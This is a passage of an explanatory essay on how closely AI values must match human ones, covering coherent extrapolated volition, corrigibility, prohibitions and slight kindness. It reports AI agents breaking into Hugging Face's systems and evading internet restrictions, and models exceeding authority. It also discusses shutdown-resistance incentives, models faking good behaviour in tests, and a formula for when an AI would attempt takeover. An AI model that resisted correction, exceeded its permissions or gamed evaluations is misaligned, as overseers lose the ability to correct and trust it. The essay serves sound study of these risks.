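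OpenAI has since added more checks of this kind. It says it now requires models like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and that it monitors everything these models do, including their written reasoning. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and restarted a large training run on 28 August only after adopting stricter requirements.

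The system has worked imperfectly. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about two and a half hours. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. That delay would hardly matter for a chatbot, but a system capable of irreversible damage might do it in much less time.

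The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for the developers' reply, since the company found a problem in internal tests and acted on it. But companies will then train and test another model. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. If a company tested 20 unsafe models in turn, changing something each time, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64%. If one did, repeated testing would have selected an unsafe model that could pass the test, even though nobody had trained it to do so.

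METR has the same worry about future models. If they show much less misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, they might be better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish which is true, because that would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

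## How close to human values an AI must be to be safe

A company that can't rule out hidden flaws in a model has to decide how large a flaw it could accept, and that depends on what it wants from the model. It might want an AI that acts on idealised human values without supervision, one that behaves like an ordinary decent person, one that follows instructions and accepts correction, or only one that refuses to cause a few kinds of catastrophe. An AI that falls far short of the first standard could still meet the last.

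### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most demanding target, proposed by Yudkowsky (2004) in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is a superintelligence that does what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one. The diamond is in box B, so that is the box he really wants, even though he asked for the other. Fred is also a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, so it is much harder to say how he would want someone to design one. He would need years of education, and by the end he might have rejected much of what he believes now. If he could live through those years several times, he would probably arrive at several different designs.

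Yudkowsky suggests three warning signs for an AI that is trying to work out people's wishes. "Spread" is how unpredictable the eventual wishes are, "muddle" is how much they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to people today. The larger these are, the more reluctant the AI should be to act, and it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't follow. That would be a decent reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor one for filling everyone's life with cheesecake now. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

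This approach wouldn't require developers to write down human values, only a procedure for extrapolating them. But they would have to get the procedure almost exactly right, because the AI would accept no correction afterwards, and slightly wrong values may lose nearly everything under extreme optimisation. Shutting down helps only with problems the AI notices. Yudkowsky still treats the approach as possible in *AGI Ruin* (2022), but he says nobody could teach it to an AI on the first attempt.

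A different objection, from Carlsmith, is that even an AI with perfect values would probably take over the world. Power would be as useful to it as to any other AI, and it would be unlikely to leave decisions to people, who quarrel and make mistakes, if it could make better decisions itself. He doubts that a benevolent dictator would be an ideal outcome, even if developers could build one.

### An ordinary decent person

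Matthew Barnett's test for a model was whether it could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. An AI that also acted on those judgements would hit the second target. One researcher defended a similar standard by pointing out that people are confused about human values and still get on with their friends, so superintelligent AIs that resembled those friends sounded broadly fine. Another replied that an AI that seemed as trustworthy as a friend would optimise so hard that it stopped being trustworthy, so on this view friends are safe partly because they can't do very much.

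Developers would specify this target mostly through examples, and it allows about as much variation as people show in ordinary life. Carlsmith imagines two honest people, Bob and Sally, who disagree about what counts as honest in some far-fetched cases but agree in nearly all everyday ones. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, their disagreement is a reason to be slightly less sure of Bob, but not to expect him to lie.

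However, decent people resist being killed or brainwashed, so an AI that copied them faithfully might resist being shut down or retrained. And nobody knows what an ordinary decent person would do with permanent power over everyone else.

### Accepting correction

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it, for instance by switching it off or changing its values, even when it would have chosen otherwise. A corrigible AI that follows instructions is close to what companies already want from an assistant, and Carlsmith defends this as the right aim for now. Such an AI has to know whose instructions to follow, understand what they mean and not work around them, but it doesn't have to share human values.

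Suppose you tell an AI to make you as much money as possible over the next ten years. If you changed your mind after a year, you would end up with less money, so the AI would have a reason to stop you. You would have to add that it mustn't stop you, resist a shutdown, or build a successor that ignores you. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about writing such additions because he thinks people can identify many of the important ones in advance and use other AIs to look for gaps. It might eventually be enough to tell the AI to behave corrigibly.

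*AGI Ruin* makes the opposing argument that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead." An AI will do worse at almost any task if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one.

Some made-up scores illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the AI expects to score 10 by continuing its task. If a shutdown scores 8, the AI gains by preventing people from pressing the switch. If a shutdown scores 12, it gains by pressing the switch itself. If a shutdown scores exactly 10, the AI is indifferent to being shut down, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working.

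Yudkowsky doesn't expect training to solve this. He compares it to teaching a special case, 222 + 222 = 555, to a system that has already learned the general rules of arithmetic. The exception might hold for sums like those in training and then fail on new ones. The comparison works only if a capable mind's pursuit of outcomes is as tightly unified as arithmetic, in which one false sum contradicts many others.

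People sometimes defend that assumption by arguing that others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Someone with circular preferences might pay to swap one thing for another until they were back where they started, with less money. Carlsmith answers that an AI can refuse to lie today and refuse again tomorrow without having circular preferences on either day. Even if refusing puts the AI at a disadvantage, the disadvantage may be too small to matter, since charisma and energy do far more for a person's success than being impossible to exploit this way.

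People also disagree about whether corrigibility would survive small mistakes in training. Some expect it to be self-correcting. An AI that was only roughly corrigible might notice that it could be more helpful with more resources, but it would also see that a corrigible AI wouldn't seize them, so people would have time to fix it. Others expect corrigibility to wear away, because an AI that accepts changes to its values could become one that doesn't and then refuse to change back. Carlsmith thinks people could counteract this by having corrigible AIs help make the next generation corrigible. Neither side has a theorem like the ones about incomplete goals.

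### Refusing particular acts

The least demanding target is an AI that refuses a limited class of acts, such as seizing power or killing people, even if its other values are quite odd. Davis's rule about admirable dead people is a minimum standard of this kind. Developers still have to specify where the class ends and how strongly the AI should avoid the acts in it.

Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of relying on such refusals in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He finds it plausible that present methods produce AIs with a mix of strange motives, and accepts that the world such an AI liked best could be worthless to people. But he argues that an AI can be safe because of motives about its own actions rather than their long-term results.

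An honest person may refuse to tell a lie even if she foresees that refusing will lead her to tell five later. If she wanted to minimise her lies, she would tell the first one. In the same way, an AI with a simple aversion to seizing power wouldn't seize it to stop other AIs from doing so.

Carlsmith then imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI could still be safe if the two also match in the dangerous situations it meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which recognise most unfamiliar cats even though an altered photo can fool them when it wouldn't fool a person. A slightly wrong concept of a cat is good enough for recognising cats, but it might fail in a search for the most catlike image possible. He thinks refusing a forbidden act is more like recognising a cat than like running that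 search.

He says that people have argued that human values are fragile, but not that corrigibility is. To do so, they would need to show that an AI with slightly different motives, which behaved identically in every test, would probably go on to seize power. This is a fair challenge to anyone who concludes that an AI would be deadly just because its motives are strange.

The comparison with classifiers is imperfect because an AI with a long-term goal searches for plans that its prohibitions allow, whereas a classifier doesn't search for pictures that will fool it. The AI's search can exploit gaps in the prohibitions, much as training can exploit errors in a reward model. For example, an AI that won't lie might find a way to take control without saying anything false. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and Carlsmith considers it one of the two biggest difficulties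 for corrigibility. The problem may be milder if the AI pursues a goal only because somebody told it to. A fault in its motive for following instructions could then also weaken its pursuit of the goal, making it less useful instead of more dangerous.

The other difficulty is deciding how much weight to give a prohibition. If the weight is too low, the AI will break the prohibition when enough is at stake. If the prohibition is absolute, the AI may be of little use, since almost anything it does has some tiny chance of breaking it. Carlsmith's best guess is that developers will need something in between.

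### Whether present methods can hit even the easiest target

Carlsmith is mainly hopeful about AIs of intermediate capability, which could do valuable safety research but wouldn't have many easy ways to take over. If they followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, he thinks people could put most of them to work on that research, even if a few sometimes misbehaved. He still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives in AIs that are smarter than people. He wants the research to produce an alternative before anyone builds a superintelligence. (He was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, but he wrote it in a personal capacity.)

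In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for an exact match with human values and would accept a powerful AI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks that even "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" is too much to ask of present techniques. Showing that an AI can be safe without perfect values doesn't answer his argument, because he expects developers to fail to meet even this minimal standard.

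One of his reasons, which Soares shares, is that an AI's good behaviour has to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones on the first try. He also doubts that weaker AIs would help. He thinks that to prevent a disaster, an AI would have to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AIs, though he means this as a rough measure of the power needed, not as a plan. He thinks any AI that could do this would be dangerous, and that one too weak to be dangerous would leave another developer free to destroy the world a few months or years later.

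*Against Muddling Through* likewise predicts that nobody will get AIs "smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel." The series allows only two ways of giving an AI human values: either writing them in or making the AI want to infer them. Getting an AI to follow instructions is a different aim, since an obedient AI needn't have human values. The series rejects that aim separately, on the grounds that aligning an AI with somebody's intent seems incoherent.

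Carlsmith replies that the step from safe to dangerous situations could be fairly small. Developers could increase an AI's capability only while it had no way of doing serious harm, test it thoroughly at its new level, and then give it more freedom. The AI that eventually had a chance to seize power would be the same one they had tested. This assumes that the AI wasn't faking good behaviour in the tests, and Carlsmith also worries that it might be. The plan also needs time, and Yudkowsky's point about other developers is a good reason to doubt there would be enough.

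Carlsmith also thinks that if pessimists learned something from Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened users in 2023, they should learn something from how rarely chatbots have behaved like that since. As of late 2025, he knew of no AI that had reasoned that its favourite world would be worthless to people and that it should therefore scheme to take over. The models that exceeded their authority in 2026 seem mostly to have been trying to complete tasks. That isn't the motive Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but it could still be dangerous if a task required a great deal of power.

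### A very slight concern for people

People might survive an AI takeover even if developers missed all four targets, as long as the AI cared about them a little. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued with Soares about this, thinks AIs could plausibly be somewhat kind to people, as people are to animals. He says humans kill cows to get something they want but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He expects humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources protecting the preferences of whatever weaker creatures exist.

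Soares grants that a trillionth might be enough, if the AI used it to satisfy people's preferences in precisely the right way. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly 20 times the power humanity uses now. Leaving the Earth all the sunlight it now receives would take about 450 trillionths. So a very small share could keep people comfortable, but it might not preserve the Earth as they know it.

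He doubts that the AI would spend its trillionth in the right way. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish. But if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead because it fits his other values, whatever the fish think of it now. An AI with a similar attitude to people might turn them into something they never wanted to be.

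In the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano objects that most people who wanted to help somebody would ask first, learn that the person didn't want to be murdered, and not murder them. He rejects the idea that this takes a rare and exact form of caring. He also doubts that training would remove kindness unless it was a disadvantage during training, but he agrees that an AI would eventually lose it after enough training on cases where it was a serious liability. His argument is therefore weaker for an AI that learns mostly by competing with others.

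Even real kindness may not count for much under pressure. A commenter under *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* says that an AI with "a sliver of kindness" from humans could resemble anyone from Buddha to Stalin, and asks how many of your own children would have to be at risk of starving before you would kill a dog for meat.

Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. They could die in a conflict during the takeover, for example, or the AI might care about them too slightly to give up what sparing them would require. He disputes only the prediction that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms, and he doesn't present slight concern as a safe goal for developers. The post describes the dispute as unresolved.

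### More capability or more authority

An AI that is safe today might not be if it became far more capable, or if people gave it wide authority and stopped supervising it. Carlsmith describes an AI's incentives in terms of how much it wants power, how content it is without it, how much it fears failure and how averse it is to the act itself. We can combine these into a rough rule, in which the AI tries to take over if

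*p* × G − (1 − *p*) × F − I > 0

Here *p* is the chance of success, G is how much better success would be for the AI than its best permitted option, F is what it would lose by failing, and I is its aversion to trying. If G is 10 and F is 20, the left-hand side comes to:

| Chance of success | Weak aversion (I = 3) | Strong aversion (I = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 | −29 |
| 50% | −8 | −17 |
| 90% | 4 | −5 |
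| 100% | 7 | −2 |

The AI with the weak aversion behaves well until its chance of success, *p*, passes about 77%. Then it tries to take over, although its values haven't changed. The AI with the strong aversion refuses even when success is certain. Greater capability raises *p* because the AI can make better plans. Greater authority also raises it, because an AI that already runs the power grid can succeed with a simpler plan.

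A more capable AI can also think of more routes to power, so its aversion to taking power is less likely to cover them all. If the aversion has a 99% chance of covering each route, independently of the others, the chance that it covers every route is about 90% for 10 routes, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, since an aversion to taking power by any means could cover nearly all the routes at once, which a list of forbidden methods would be much worse at doing.

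The two changes affect the four targets differently:

| Target | The AI becomes far more capable | The AI gains wide authority without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised human values | It may extrapolate people's wishes better, but any error in the procedure does more damage | The target already assumes this, so nobody can correct an error |
| An ordinary decent person | Everyday judgement has to cover options that no person has ever had | It has the temptations of a dictator and no one to restrain it |
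| Accepting correction | People may no longer understand its plans well enough to correct them | It would accept correction, but nobody is checking whether it needs any |
| Refusing catastrophic acts | It can find more ways around the prohibition | The prohibition may hold, but harm that it doesn't cover can build up |

Getting an AI to accept correction is a good target, but it loses most of its value when people stop supervising the AI. Refusing catastrophic acts depends less on supervision, which is a reason to want both. Neither gives much protection if the AI's motives change as it becomes more capable and it no longer has the aversion to such acts that people tested.

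Supervision also becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. The Argument's reviewer compares people planning to contain a superintelligence to a crowd of five-year-olds planning to raid the cookies. Young children will lie to one parent about what the other said, without realising that parents can text each other. Other AIs could help people supervise, but Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that this is unlikely to work for the brain-like AIs he expects.

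People have more direct control over an AI's authority than over how its motives change. A company can give a model access to one bank account before giving it access to a thousand, and can revoke that access, but only while the model is still unable to prevent it.
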